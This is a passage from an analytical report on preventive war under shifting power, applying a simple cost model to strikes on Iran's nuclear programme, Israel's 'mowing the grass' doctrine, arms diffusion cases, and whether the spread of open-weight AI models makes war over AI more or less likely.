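Retaliation raises k. Iran fired more than 550 ballistic missiles at Israel during the 12-day war in June. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group said Iran planned to fire 2,000 at once in the next war to overwhelm Israel's defences. Rebuilding its missiles first therefore helps Iran protect its nuclear programme, because it can retaliate more heavily for each later strike.

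Secrecy weakens repeated strikes because the attacker has to notice a recovery before it can interrupt it. If the rival has a one-in-five chance each time of recovering unseen and completing its rise, the value of the policy falls from 1.19 to 0.86, and the chance that the rival has succeeded by the fifth recovery is about two in three. An attacker that can't see the recovery may strike early to be safe. If it strikes every two periods at a rival that needs four to recover, the total cost is 2.63 and almost none of the gain is left. Iran's exclusion of inspectors from its damaged sites makes both problems worse.

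The 2026 war with Iran resembles the example in which the second strike requires more and achieves less, but it is a poor test of repeated strikes on a nuclear programme because it had wider aims.

The rival's adaptation can also help the attacker. Tunnels take years to dig and use money that could have gone into the weapon, and the covert route Iraq took after the Osirak raid was slow. T shrinks only if the rival's growing skill at rebuilding saves more time than hiding adds.

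### Fighting to hold off a shift

If each attack holds off the rival's rise for only one period, the attacker has to keep fighting. Many civil wars look like this. Powell cites Fearon's finding that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more and a tenth last more than 25. Powell suspects that opponents who would accept a reasonable offer settle early, and that long wars begin when one side becomes confident that it faces an opponent it is unwilling or unable to satisfy.

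*Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power* (Powell 2012) explains such wars with a model of a weak state, where factions fight and the government has no effective monopoly on force. The faction in government will grow stronger as the state consolidates, and it would like to offer its opponents a share of power in return for peace. No such deal holds, because the government can't commit to not exploiting its stronger position later (National Science Foundation 2009, summarizing research it funded). Fighting often impedes consolidation, so the opposition has a reason to keep fighting even if it has little hope of winning.

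In Powell's model, the factions fight while the distribution of power is shifting rapidly, and make deals when it is stable or shifting slowly. If the shift speeds up again, fighting resumes. A government can consolidate its power without fighting if it does so slowly enough. Powell also finds that fighting now instead of later can reduce total losses.

The running example is a simpler model than his, but it produces the same pattern. Suppose the declining side can hold off the shift only by fighting continuously, and it loses 0.2 in each period of fighting. Its losses from fighting forever come to 2, less than the 2.64 that holding off the shift is worth, so it fights. If the expected shift falls from 0.4 to 0.2, holding it off is worth only 1.2, so the declining side settles. If the expected shift grows back to 0.4, the declining side resumes fighting.

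So a long war of this kind ends because the rival's rise slows, even if neither side is exhausted. But if the rival keeps its designs, strikes only postpone its sudden jump in power without making it smaller, so the attacker's reason to strike again never fades.

Outside actors can change this. Fearon and Laitin studied 30 civil wars, chosen at random from the 139 that began after 1945, and found that changes in foreign support for one side often coincided with the end of the war. Most of the foreign governments seem to have changed their support for reasons unrelated to the fighting. For a rival under repeated attack, the equivalent would be an ally that starts or stops protecting and supplying it.

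Outside money could also pay for a settlement. Powell notes that access to capital markets or foreign aid increases what the rising side can hand over today. Liu and Wen cite a 2022 paper in which Krainin and colleagues find that the commitment problem can be solved if rival states can use a capital market. But peace requires a larger transfer when the declining state can strike repeatedly at low cost. The best peaceful offer fell 0.64 short of what that state could get from war, and it falls 1.19 short of what the state gets from a strike every four periods at a cost of 0.5 each. The rising state would be willing to borrow that much to avoid the strikes, but lenders might not lend to a country that could be bombed before it repaid them.

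### Mowing the grass

Israel's policy towards the armed groups on its borders is the closest any government has come to a doctrine of repeated strikes. Inbar and Shamir's *Mowing the Grass* (2013) describes it as a strategy for a conflict that Israel cannot resolve. Israel tolerates a good deal of provocation, then uses heavy force to destroy its enemies' capabilities, hoping that the shock will bring a period of quiet. It does not expect a political settlement. The paper's cases are the 2002 operation in the West Bank, the 2006 war against the Lebanese group Hezbollah, and the 2008–09 and 2012 operations against the Palestinian group Hamas in Gaza.

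Israel's operations against Hamas are an imperfect match for preventive war, because Hamas was never about to overtake Israel, and Israel gained quiet from each operation rather than a delay in a shift of power. But the operations fit the structure of the formula, since each had a cost, they were repeated at intervals, and they had no expected end.

Inbar (2016), in *There Are No Shortcuts to a Victory against Hamas*, defends "mowing the lawn" on the grounds that nobody has a better doctrine. Kuperwasser wanted Israel to disarm Hamas and stop it from rearming between rounds, since each operation damaged its infrastructure but left it free to return with better weapons. Inbar replied, under the heading "Sadly, 'Mowing the Lawn' Is Best", that Hamas has deep roots in Palestinian society, especially in Gaza, and that no single operation could permanently destroy its capabilities.

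In Gaza, T did not decline steadily. Israel carried out large operations in the winter of 2008–09, November 2012, the summer of 2014 and May 2021, so the gaps were nearly four years, less than two and nearly seven, with smaller exchanges in between. Deaths on the Israeli side also varied, with six in 2012 and more than 70 in 2014.

Those figures leave out most of the dead. The 2014 war killed over 2,000 Palestinians, and according to Pinfold's *Israel never stopped mowing the grass* (2026), Israel killed over 1,100 civilians in Lebanon in 2006. In the formula, k counts only the attacker's losses, so a policy can pass the test and still be indefensible because of the people it kills. Deaths on the other side enter k only if they bring sanctions, isolation or revenge.

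On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Two weeks later, Shamir wrote in *The End of Mowing the Grass* (2023), a paper for Israel's BESA Center, that Israeli deterrence had completely collapsed. He now wanted Israel to dismantle the Hamas government and destroy its military capabilities. Otherwise, he argued, Israelis would not feel safe enough to return to the towns near Gaza, and Israel's other enemies would take the attack as a model.

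In *Hamas attack proved two working assumptions wrong*, Zisser blames beliefs that the quiet years had encouraged. Israeli leaders had assumed that Hamas cared most about keeping its rule in Gaza and would cooperate in exchange for economic benefits. They had also assumed that no sane organisation would risk its existence by taking on the strongest country in the Middle East.

A policy of repeated strikes can look successful for a long time and still be a mistake. In the first row of the table, the attacker gains 0.41 per round. Suppose that leaving the enemy in place also carries a 10% risk per round of a disaster with a loss of 5. The expected loss of 0.5 per round would exceed the gain. The attacker would still have about a two-in-three chance of getting through four rounds without a disaster, so four quiet rounds would be weak evidence that the policy is sound.

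Pinfold's conclusion differs from Shamir's. He agrees that until October 2023 Israel consistently got the return to the status quo that it wanted. In his view, Israel then used the same method against more enemies while its leaders talked of total victory and regime change without a coherent plan for either. By April 2026, Hamas still had significant power over Gaza, Hezbollah was still a coherent fighting force and Iran's regime was still in office. He thinks the result may be an endless, expanding war. If Pinfold is right, Shamir correctly saw that repeated strikes had failed, but the decisive victory Shamir wanted instead was not available either, as Inbar had argued.

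### Can the threat of the next strike prevent rebuilding?

If the rival never tried to rebuild, the attacker would keep the old balance and lose only the 0.5 from the first strike, instead of 1.45. Debs and Monteiro find that the threat of attack can deter visible investments in weapons, which suggests that a rival might not try to rebuild.

Suppose that rebuilding costs the rival 0.5 and takes four periods. Completing the rise would be worth 2.64 to it at that point, or 1.73 today. It will therefore try again unless it puts the chance of being hit before it finishes above about 71%. If the strike would also do it 0.5 of other damage, such as harm to its wider economy, a 60% chance is enough to deter it.

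The rival must therefore believe that the attacker will notice the rebuilding and still want to strike. As long as a strike is worth its cost, the rival can believe the second part without relying on the attacker's promises. But adaptation weakens the deterrent as well as the strikes, because the rival can make the same calculation as the attacker. Once it has buried its programme so well that a strike would cost 1 and delay the programme by three periods, it knows that the attacker would lose by striking.

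Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on who governs the attacking country and what other concerns they have. Ben Ari reports that President Trump was holding off new attacks on Iran ahead of the American midterm elections. A rival that needs only months to recover can do so during such a pause, but one that needs ten years will face several governments, any of which might strike.

Iran's behaviour since June 2025 is mixed evidence. Katz's plan covered both its nuclear and its missile programmes. Iran rebuilt the missiles quickly, but international inspectors have seen no repairs at the damaged nuclear sites. The threat may have deterred the nuclear work, which was more likely to bring an American attack. Iran can also fire finished missiles during the next attack, while a half-built enrichment plant would only give its attackers another target. But the difference may have little to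 do with deterrence. Kuperwasser points out that Iran lost its uranium-conversion plant and much of its equipment for weapons work, and may not be able to reach its enriched uranium under the rubble.

Finally, the rival must believe that it will be left alone if it doesn't rebuild. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, although Iran had not repaired its damaged enrichment plants. Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude that restraint had not protected them, even if the missiles or the work at Pickaxe Mountain had helped to provoke the attack.

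Copyable knowledge makes this reassurance harder to give. A rival can show inspectors an empty building, but it can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a design or that its engineers have forgotten their work. If the attacker treats that surviving knowledge as a reason to strike, the rival can do nothing to avoid the next attack and has little to lose by rebuilding.

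## What if the capability has already spread to many actors?

Other states can often copy the same knowledge that a rival can hide from an attacker. By the time a government decides to attack, several states may be gaining power from the same technology or may already have it. The examples so far had one declining state and one rising state, so we can't tell from them what attacking one of several rivals would achieve.

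### Counting the rivals

In the running example, the declining state loses 2.64 if it lets the shift happen. The two cases below spread the same loss over n states or groups that hold the capability. Both are illustrations made for this report, not published results.

Each rival that holds the capability might add to the declining state's loss by using its new strength to demand some of that state's territory or trade. If n rivals each add an equal share, permanently stopping one of them recovers 2.64/n. A war that costs 2 is therefore worthwhile against a sole rival, but not against one of two, because it would recover only 1.32.

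Now suppose that any single holder can do all the harm, for example by releasing an engineered disease. The attacker then gains nothing until it has stopped all n holders. Stopping them all costs n × k and gains the full 2.64.

| Holders | Gain from stopping one, if the loss adds up | Gain from stopping one, if any holder can do the harm | Cost of stopping all, at 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.5 |
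| 2 | 1.32 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0 | 3 |

A strike that costs 0.5 and permanently ends a programme is worthwhile against up to five holders. But if the strike only delays the programme for four periods, it is already a mistake against one of two rivals, because it recovers only 0.45, less than it costs.

The attacker spends 2.5 on a campaign against five holders and recovers 2.64 in both cases, if every strike works. If it stops only three, it spends 1.5. It then recovers 1.58 if each holder adds to the loss, but nothing if any remaining holder can do the harm.

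Failed strikes and rebuilding also matter more when one holder is enough to pose the threat. If each strike has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all five work is 59%, and the expected gain falls to 1.56. If each holder then has a 10% chance per period of rebuilding, a single rival would take ten periods on average to rebuild, but the first of five would take only about two and a half.

### What the other states do

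A war between two states can help a third that stays out of it. Suppose three states are equally strong, and a state's chance of beating another is its share of the two states' combined strength. One of them destroys a rival's programme and loses a third of its own strength in the fighting. The bystander's chance of beating the attacker rises from 50% to 60%, so the attacker has held back one rival but become weaker relative to the other.

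Another of the attacker's enemies may join the war before it ends. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War*, which models a central state with an enemy on each side, finds that a war on one front can start a war on the other because its outcome will change the balance of power there. One enemy may join preventively while the central state is fighting the other, as in the Napoleonic Wars. The central state may also attack one enemy early to gain an advantage over the other, which is the paper's interpretation of the First World War.

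If several states want to stop the same rival, each would prefer another to do it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose two states would each gain 2.64 if either attacked, but attacking would reduce the attacker's gain by 2, and each must decide without knowing what the other will do. Attacking is then worth 0.64, and waiting is worth the same if the other state attacks 24% of the time. In the symmetric equilibrium, each attacks with that probability, so the chance that at least one attacks is 43%. With five such states, that chance falls to 29%, whereas a single state would certainly attack.

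Free-riding matters less when an attacker loses little by attacking. If that loss is 0.5, the chance that at least one of two states attacks is 96%. Free-riding also matters less when one state has far more at stake than the others, as Israel did with the Iraqi and Syrian reactors.

States can also change their minds about whether they want the rival stopped. In 1964 American officials hoped for Soviet help against China's nuclear programme. In August 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Americans gave him no encouragement, and by then President Nixon was becoming interested in China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

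A war may also persuade bystanders to arm. Suppose a weapons programme would cost a bystander 1 and bring benefits of 0.8, so it doesn't start one. If the war convinces it that it faces a 10% chance of an attack that would do damage of 3, and that the weapon would prevent the attack, the programme's expected benefit rises to 1.1 and the bystander goes ahead. If the attacker stops one of two rivals and one bystander starts a programme, there are two rivals again. Other bystanders may decide that a programme is too dangerous to start, and it is hard to predict how many will react each way.

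### Can three states agree?

A third state can also make a peaceful settlement harder to find. With two states, a bargaining range always exists because both are considering the same possible war, and avoiding its costs leaves something to share. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) models three states that disagree about a policy, represented as a point on a line. The winner of a war sets the policy it prefers. All three states know each other's strength and costs, and agreements are binding, so neither private information nor the commitment problem can cause a war.

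In one of his examples the states are equally strong. State A wants a policy of 0, B wants 0.5 and C wants 1. Fighting itself would reduce A's payoff by 0.125 and C's by 0.1, in the same units. If only A and C existed, each would expect a war to produce an average policy of 0.5, so both would accept anything between 0.4 and 0.625. But A could also attack B, which would produce an average of 0.25, so A rejects any policy above 0.375. C would still fight A rather than accept less than 0.4, so no policy satisfies both A and C.

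In this example peace survives because C would join a war that A started against B. A would then face two opponents and expect an average policy of 0.5, so it goes back to accepting anything up to 0.625. The prospect of C joining doesn't prevent war if B is three times as strong as each of the others and wants a policy of 0.1, and A loses 0.1 from fighting instead of 0.125. A then rejects anything above 0.36 even though it expects C to join, while C still insists on 0.4, so no policy satisfies both.

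Wars of this kind are rare in Gallop's model, occurring in about 1% of the almost 6.9 million combinations of strengths, costs and preferences he tried. He also notes that about 15% of interstate disputes involving more than two actors have become wars, compared with 2% of disputes between two. That gap probably exaggerates the effect of having more actors, since a dispute that is already serious is more likely to draw in other states.

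Gallop's result applies to disputes over policy. When three states divide a good that each wants for itself, Gallop finds that a peaceful division always exists. Krainin's *Multilateral War Bargaining* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion with a one-round model in which the threat of war shapes alliances but war never happens. The running example is about dividing a good, so Gallop's extra cause of war doesn't arise there. But whether a state may keep a weapons programme at all looks more like a policy dispute, and Gallop gives Iran's nuclear programme as an example.

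Neither of those models lets power shift over time. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) allows any number of countries, whose strength varies over time and depends partly on how much they consume. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and soon spreads to all of them. Peace is easier to sustain among less patient countries when they are equally strong, or when something preserves the inequalities between them. The number of countries has no consistent effect. This is a reason not to treat 2.64/n as a general law that more rivals mean less war. The formula describes one state's reasons for attacking one rival, and adding states also adds potential attackers.

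### Muskets, the atomic monopoly and the 1967 war

The period in which a technology is spreading can be more dangerous than the period after it has spread. In the model that Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, propose, two states bargain while a new weapon may reach either of them by chance in each round. Once both have it, there is no further shift to prevent and they settle. War is possible when only one has it. Write h for the holder's chance of winning while it is the only one, h′ for its chance once the rival has the weapon too, c for what a war costs each side in every later period, and λ for the chance per period that the rival gets the weapon. The holder attacks if

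h − c + [δλ/(1 − δ)](h − h′) > 1 + [δλ/(1 − δ)] × 2c.

With h = 0.7, h′ = 0.3, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the holder attacks if λ, the rival's chance of getting the weapon in each period, is above about 22%. If h′ were 0.5 or more, the shift would be no larger than the combined costs of 0.2, and no value of λ would lead to war. Copying matters here because Bas and Coe assume that a state is at least as likely to get a weapon after its rival has one as before, since the state then knows that the weapon works and can try to steal it.

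War ends the spread for good in this model. For simplicity, Bas and Coe left out limited attacks that only lower the chance of diffusion for a time.

Bas and Coe apply their model to the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European ships traded muskets to Māori tribes on the northern coast. Those tribes began raiding southern tribes that had none, and the fighting lasted almost 30 years. Some estimates put Māori losses at more than a quarter of the population. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes attacked because they expected the ships to reach their rivals soon and wanted to use their advantage while it lasted. No tribe could have cut off the supply, because nobody knew where the next ship would land.

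The case is suggestive, but muskets also made conquest easier, as did potatoes, another European import, which could feed war parties on long raids. A tribe with no fear of the future might have launched the same raids. Historians often cite the spread of muskets to nearly every tribe as one reason the wars ended, which fits the model's prediction of peace once both sides are armed.

The end of the American nuclear monopoly shows how a government can miss its chance to stop a rival. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note that included the words "drop one on Stalin", but he never ordered an attack. Historians usually explain this by the losses such a war would have brought or by moral objections. Bas and Coe add that American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely test a bomb by 1953, with a small chance of a test in 1951 or 1952. A government that expects to have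 years before its rival gets the bomb has good reason to put off a war, but the Soviet test came in 1949. Bas and Coe admit that their model can't show which explanation is right.

Bas and Coe's example of war before anyone has the weapon is the Six-Day War of 1967. Egypt and Israel both had nuclear programmes, but Israel was much closer to a bomb, so Egypt had a reason to attack first. On one reading of the evidence, Israel feared an Egyptian strike on its reactor at Dimona and attacked Egypt's air force to prevent it. They acknowledge that historians dispute this account.

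### Spread through a supplier

In all three cases the weapon, or the knowledge behind it, came from outside the region. Bas and Coe conclude that competition between major powers can cause wars elsewhere, and note that France helped Israel's nuclear programme and China helped Pakistan's. They advise suppliers who want to avoid such wars to change their arms transfers slowly and to match what the other side's patron provides.

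Pakistan later became a source itself. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the uranium-enrichment company Urenco and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. From the late 1980s, he and a network of businessmen in several countries sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran's first centrifuges at Natanz followed one of these designs. Libya also received drawings of a warhead.

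Bombing one customer of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network would have left it free to sell to the others. Intelligence work and political pressure shut the network down. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programmes that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

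Libya had progressed slowly, setting up only a few centrifuges despite having the drawings and thousands of parts. In 2011, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, which may also have made other governments warier of disarming. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that giving up the programme had left Libya open to attack.

### Published model weights

AI models can spread without smuggling because some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A government that later destroyed such a developer's data centres would still face the copies others had made.

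In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. The average gap was 8 points on an index that combines many tests into one score, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points.

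Later figures are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

The lag is longer for some skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months for hacking and related work, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

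These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied in full to the four-month estimate, the true gap would be closer to eight months. But private tests might exaggerate the gap, according to the post, because testers sometimes run open models through outside companies that may not run them as well as they could.

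The lag limits what a preventive attacker can gain by destroying a rival's model. If an attack somehow destroyed every copy of a leading Chinese model, the Chinese government could probably download an equally capable one four months later. In the running example, with periods of a year, a four-month delay is worth at most 0.09 and a seven-month delay 0.16, so an attack could be worthwhile only if the attacker lost very little by it.

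More developers could also produce such models than the cost of the most advanced ones suggests. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and the model scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

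In practice, a small number of companies publish open-weight models. The research firm RedMonk found that nearly all the largest and most capable ones in 2026 were Chinese, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. A report RedMonk cites found that Chinese models accounted for 63% of companies' usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in early July 2026, up from 4.5% at the start of 2025.

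The spread of open models could slow without any attack. RedMonk says developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons, and Meta has moved from its open Llama models to a closed one, Muse Spark. Governments have less control over models that have already been released. When the White House suggested in July 2026 that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, 235 companies signed a letter against restricting open models.

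### Many copies, few chips

Many states may hold a model's weights without being real rivals, since few have the data centres to run it at scale. RedMonk judged Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, too large for users to run on their own machines.

Suppose that 50 states have downloaded the same model, and that one of them has 80% of the chips they can run it on. If the declining state's loss depends on how much work the model does for its rivals, that one state accounts for 2.11 of the total loss of 2.64, and the other 49 together account for 0.53. Permanently stopping the largest rival would then justify a war that costs 2. Such a war would be worthwhile only if the target had at least about 76% of the chips. A strike that costs 0.5 and permanently stops its target would be worthwhile against a rival with as little as 19%.

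Attackers can also find large holders of chips more easily than holders of files. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that the supply chain for advanced chips is so expensive and concentrated that governments could know where most of the chips are. He thinks this would make it feasible to check that the most advanced AI projects comply with an agreement, though not the many smaller ones. Knowing where the chips are would also help a government choose targets.

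But chips are easier to replace than in this example, and an attack would encourage other states to buy more. If the attacker destroys the largest rival's data centres and the next three states double theirs, capacity will be less concentrated among its rivals than before, and its next attack will recover less.

The counter-argument fails for dangers that need little computing power. In the same collection, Fearon says he worries most that AGI could let individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. If a published model could teach someone to do that, anyone who had the model and a few chips could do so, and n would run into the thousands. At a loss of 0.5 per attack, stopping only a thousand holders would lose 500 to save 2.64.

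Nobody knows how close published models are to this point. According to @IT's account of the RedMonk analysis, critics of the fear reply that making a biological weapon is far harder in practice than attacking software. Malicious software better fits the case in which any holder can do the harm, because advanced models could bring the cost of writing it close to zero.

Defences against such a danger have an advantage over attacks because they can work against every holder at once. A vaccine stockpile or software patch that halved the harm would be worth 1.32 in the example, whether there were two holders or two thousand. Fearon thinks the United States and China might have a common interest in limiting the spread of these capabilities, but he expects the technology's peaceful uses to make limiting it extremely difficult.

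Governments would also have less time to act than they did with nuclear weapons. Eighty years after the first atomic bomb, nine states have one. By Barry's figures, only a few closed developers have an AI model with a given level of hacking skill for six or seven months before anyone can download a model that matches it. To attack while few actors had the capability, a government would have to recognise the danger, decide on war and win it within that time.

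## Does copyable knowledge make war less likely, or only change when and how it is fought?

A government gains less from an attack that can't destroy what its rival knows, so preventive wars should be less common. But a government may attack sooner, while the knowledge is still in one place, or fight to get rid of the rival altogether. It may also be wrong about whether copies exist.

### Attacking before the knowledge spreads

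When the rival's odds of winning were due to jump on a known date, the declining state did best to wait until the last period before the jump. Now suppose the rival will copy its designs to hidden sites some time before that date. An attack before the copying would stop the rise for good, but a later one would gain too little to be worthwhile. The last good moment to attack therefore comes earlier. The attack is also worth less, because the declining state bears the losses of war at once but benefits only from the date of the jump.

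| Periods between the spread and the jump | Highest cost worth paying just before the spread |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.32 |

A war that costs 2 is still worthwhile for the declining state if the knowledge spreads no more than two periods before the jump, so copying only makes that war happen sooner. If the knowledge spreads earlier than that, the declining state never attacks. For a war that costs 1, the limit is nine periods.

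Uncertainty about when the rival's power will jump encourages a declining state to attack sooner. If the jump is three periods away and the loss from attacking is 1, the declining state would normally wait, because waiting postpones that loss. But if the designs have more than about a 10% chance of reaching the hidden sites in each period, it does better by attacking at once.

In early 2012 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity", with enough of its enrichment work under the mountain at Fordow to survive an Israeli attack. This gave Israel a deadline to attack before the plant was too well protected, much as a state trying to suppress a design must attack before it is copied. Israel let the deadline pass, perhaps partly because the United States had heavier bombs and could attack later, as it did in 2025.

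AI training methods often spread long before anyone builds a system that alarms a rival government, and this discourages war. The weights of a finished model are more likely to lead to war. The developer can copy them as soon as training ends, but its power grows only when it runs the model on a large scale, perhaps months later. An attacker that wants to prevent copying has to act before training ends, when it knows least about what the model can do. After that, it can only delay its rival by destroying chips. The threats behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would also have to take effect before training ends.

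According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), model weights can be stolen without detection, and the first state to deploy weapons based on AGI might gain an irreversible advantage. The paper calls the result a "digital first-strike" incentive and argues that existing treaties cannot address it. But the incentive depends on the advantage lasting, which copying makes less likely.

### Fighting for more than a delay

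A government that finds limited strikes useless may choose a larger war instead of peace. In the running example, Powell's war of elimination leaves the declining state 0.64 better off than peace would, no matter how much of the rival's knowledge would survive a strike. The table compares this war with a policy of repeated strikes that cost 0.5 each.

| Periods gained by each strike | Result of repeated strikes | Result of a war of elimination |
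|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.19 | +0.64 |
| 3 | +0.80 | +0.64 |
| 2 | +0.01 | +0.64 |
| 1 | −2.36 | +0.64 |

If surviving designs cut the delay from four periods to two, the declining state's best choice changes from a series of strikes to a war of elimination.

Dan Reiter argues in How Wars End (2009) that a government has a reason to fight on for complete victory if it expects its enemy to break any settlement. In Korea, one of his cases, American-led forces drove back the North Korean army in 1950, then crossed the old border and tried to unify the country, partly because a surviving North Korea could have attacked again. China then entered the war. The United States settled for much less in 1953 because total victory would have required a far larger war.

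In Logics of War (2013), Alex Weisiger connects the commitment problem with unusually long and deadly wars. One of his cases is the war Paraguay fought against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870. The three allies agreed by treaty to fight until they overthrew Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López, and the war ended only when Brazilian soldiers killed him. Some historians think more than half of Paraguay's people died, though others put the figure far lower. The book relies on selected cases, and governments also demand total victory for other reasons, such as anger at the enemy.

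Even total victory leaves copies of the knowledge in other countries. Removing the rival government is enough if the attacker fears that government in particular, but not if the attacker fears the capability itself, because another state can use the copies to develop it.

Total victory can also lead to a long and deadly occupation. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 settled the question of an Iraqi bomb, but about 4,500 American troops and far more Iraqis died in the years of war that followed. In the example, no attack is worthwhile for the declining state if an occupation adds more than 0.64 to the cost of the war. The added cost would almost certainly be larger against a nuclear-armed rival. Copyable knowledge seems most likely to lead to larger wars against states without nuclear weapons and to discourage attacks on states that have them.

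### Not knowing whether copies exist

Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can show roughly how much computing a rival's data centres can do, but much less about the algorithms running there or the abilities of the resulting models. He expects a rival's AI to become harder to assess as developers keep their best models to themselves for longer, although well-placed spies would help.

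A hidden backup is harder still to detect. Suppose an attack would stop the rise for good if the rival has no backup, leaving the attacker 1.64 better off, but would fail if the rival has one, leaving the attacker 1 worse off. The attack is worthwhile if the attacker puts the chance of a backup below about 62%. If it correctly puts the chance at 50%, it will attack, and half the time it will lose 1 without stopping the rise. If it correctly puts the chance at 70%, it will hold back, and 30% of the time it will miss a gain of 1.64.

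The rival can prove that it has a backup, for example by closing its main site and running the model somewhere else, but it can't prove that it has none. Proving that a backup exists discourages a limited strike but gives the attacker a reason to consider a larger war. If the rival has abandoned its programme, its opponent may still attack because it can't rule out a hidden copy, much as the declining state in Debs and Monteiro's model may attack on suspicion of hidden investment.

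### Would anyone fight over AI?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, identify the variables that create pressure for preventive war and apply them to three AGI scenarios. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. They reach the same finding in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

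Based on the models, one possible reason for the difference is that a state that already has the technology knows what it can do and is as strong as it will ever be relative to its rivals. A state that wants to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, often from the weaker position. But copying weakens the case for the war that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely, one to preserve a monopoly, because destroying a rival's model gains little if the rival can soon download an equivalent one. To attack anyway, the monopolist would need to believe that a few more months would make its advantage permanent.

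*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt that states would fight. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed state over work that looks harmless. But disbelief is unreliable protection against war, because a single alarming demonstration could end it. The paper also warns that this disbelief could lead governments to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

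*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that a state behind in a race to superintelligence might rationally strike first. It cites a war game in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. People in an exercise don't risk their own cities, so this is weak evidence of what governments would do, but it suggests that leaders' beliefs about a first-mover advantage matter a great deal. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, describes a dilemma for experts, who must choose between explaining to policymakers how much powerful AI could change and saying little in the hope that its arrival brings stability.

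In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI could undo nuclear deterrence because disarming a well-prepared opponent would be very hard. An attacker would have to find and destroy the opponent's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time. That would take thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test the whole plan in advance. The opponent can also add decoys, move its weapons at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop the opponent from smuggling in a bomb.

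Fearon argues that nuclear weapons turned great-power conflict from a wrestling match into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. Size and wealth matter much less in this kind of contest. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

This argument gives no reason to think that states without nuclear weapons are safer. Fearon also concedes that an AI system able to disable an opponent's military communications could greatly help a conventional attack, at least for a while, and that states' efforts to restore a weakened deterrent could create new dangers.

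Delaney disagrees with him about the size of the shift, and thinks a state that alone developed superintelligence would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning power that no other country could meaningfully constrain. A reader who had also investigated the question replied that the chance was below 10%.

In the running example, suppose the declining state would lose everything it has under the old balance, worth 7.6, if its rival gained the advantage. Suppose also that the only harm an attack risks is an equally ruinous nuclear war. If the attack ended the threat for good, it would be worthwhile whenever the advantage was more likely than nuclear war. But if the rival would recover in five years, the attack secures only 41% of that benefit. If the chance of the advantage is 50%, the attack is worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear war is below about 20%. If the chance is 10%,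 the limit is about 4%.

### Bargaining over the sources of power

A rising state could avoid an attack by giving up some of its future strength. Chadefaux adds this option to the standard two-period model by letting states bargain over the resources that decide wars, as well as over territory. In his basic version war never occurs, however large or rapid the shift in power would have been. His example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States was building a fleet that would have overtaken Britain's, and the two countries agreed with Japan, France and Italy to limit their navies. The deal involved scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

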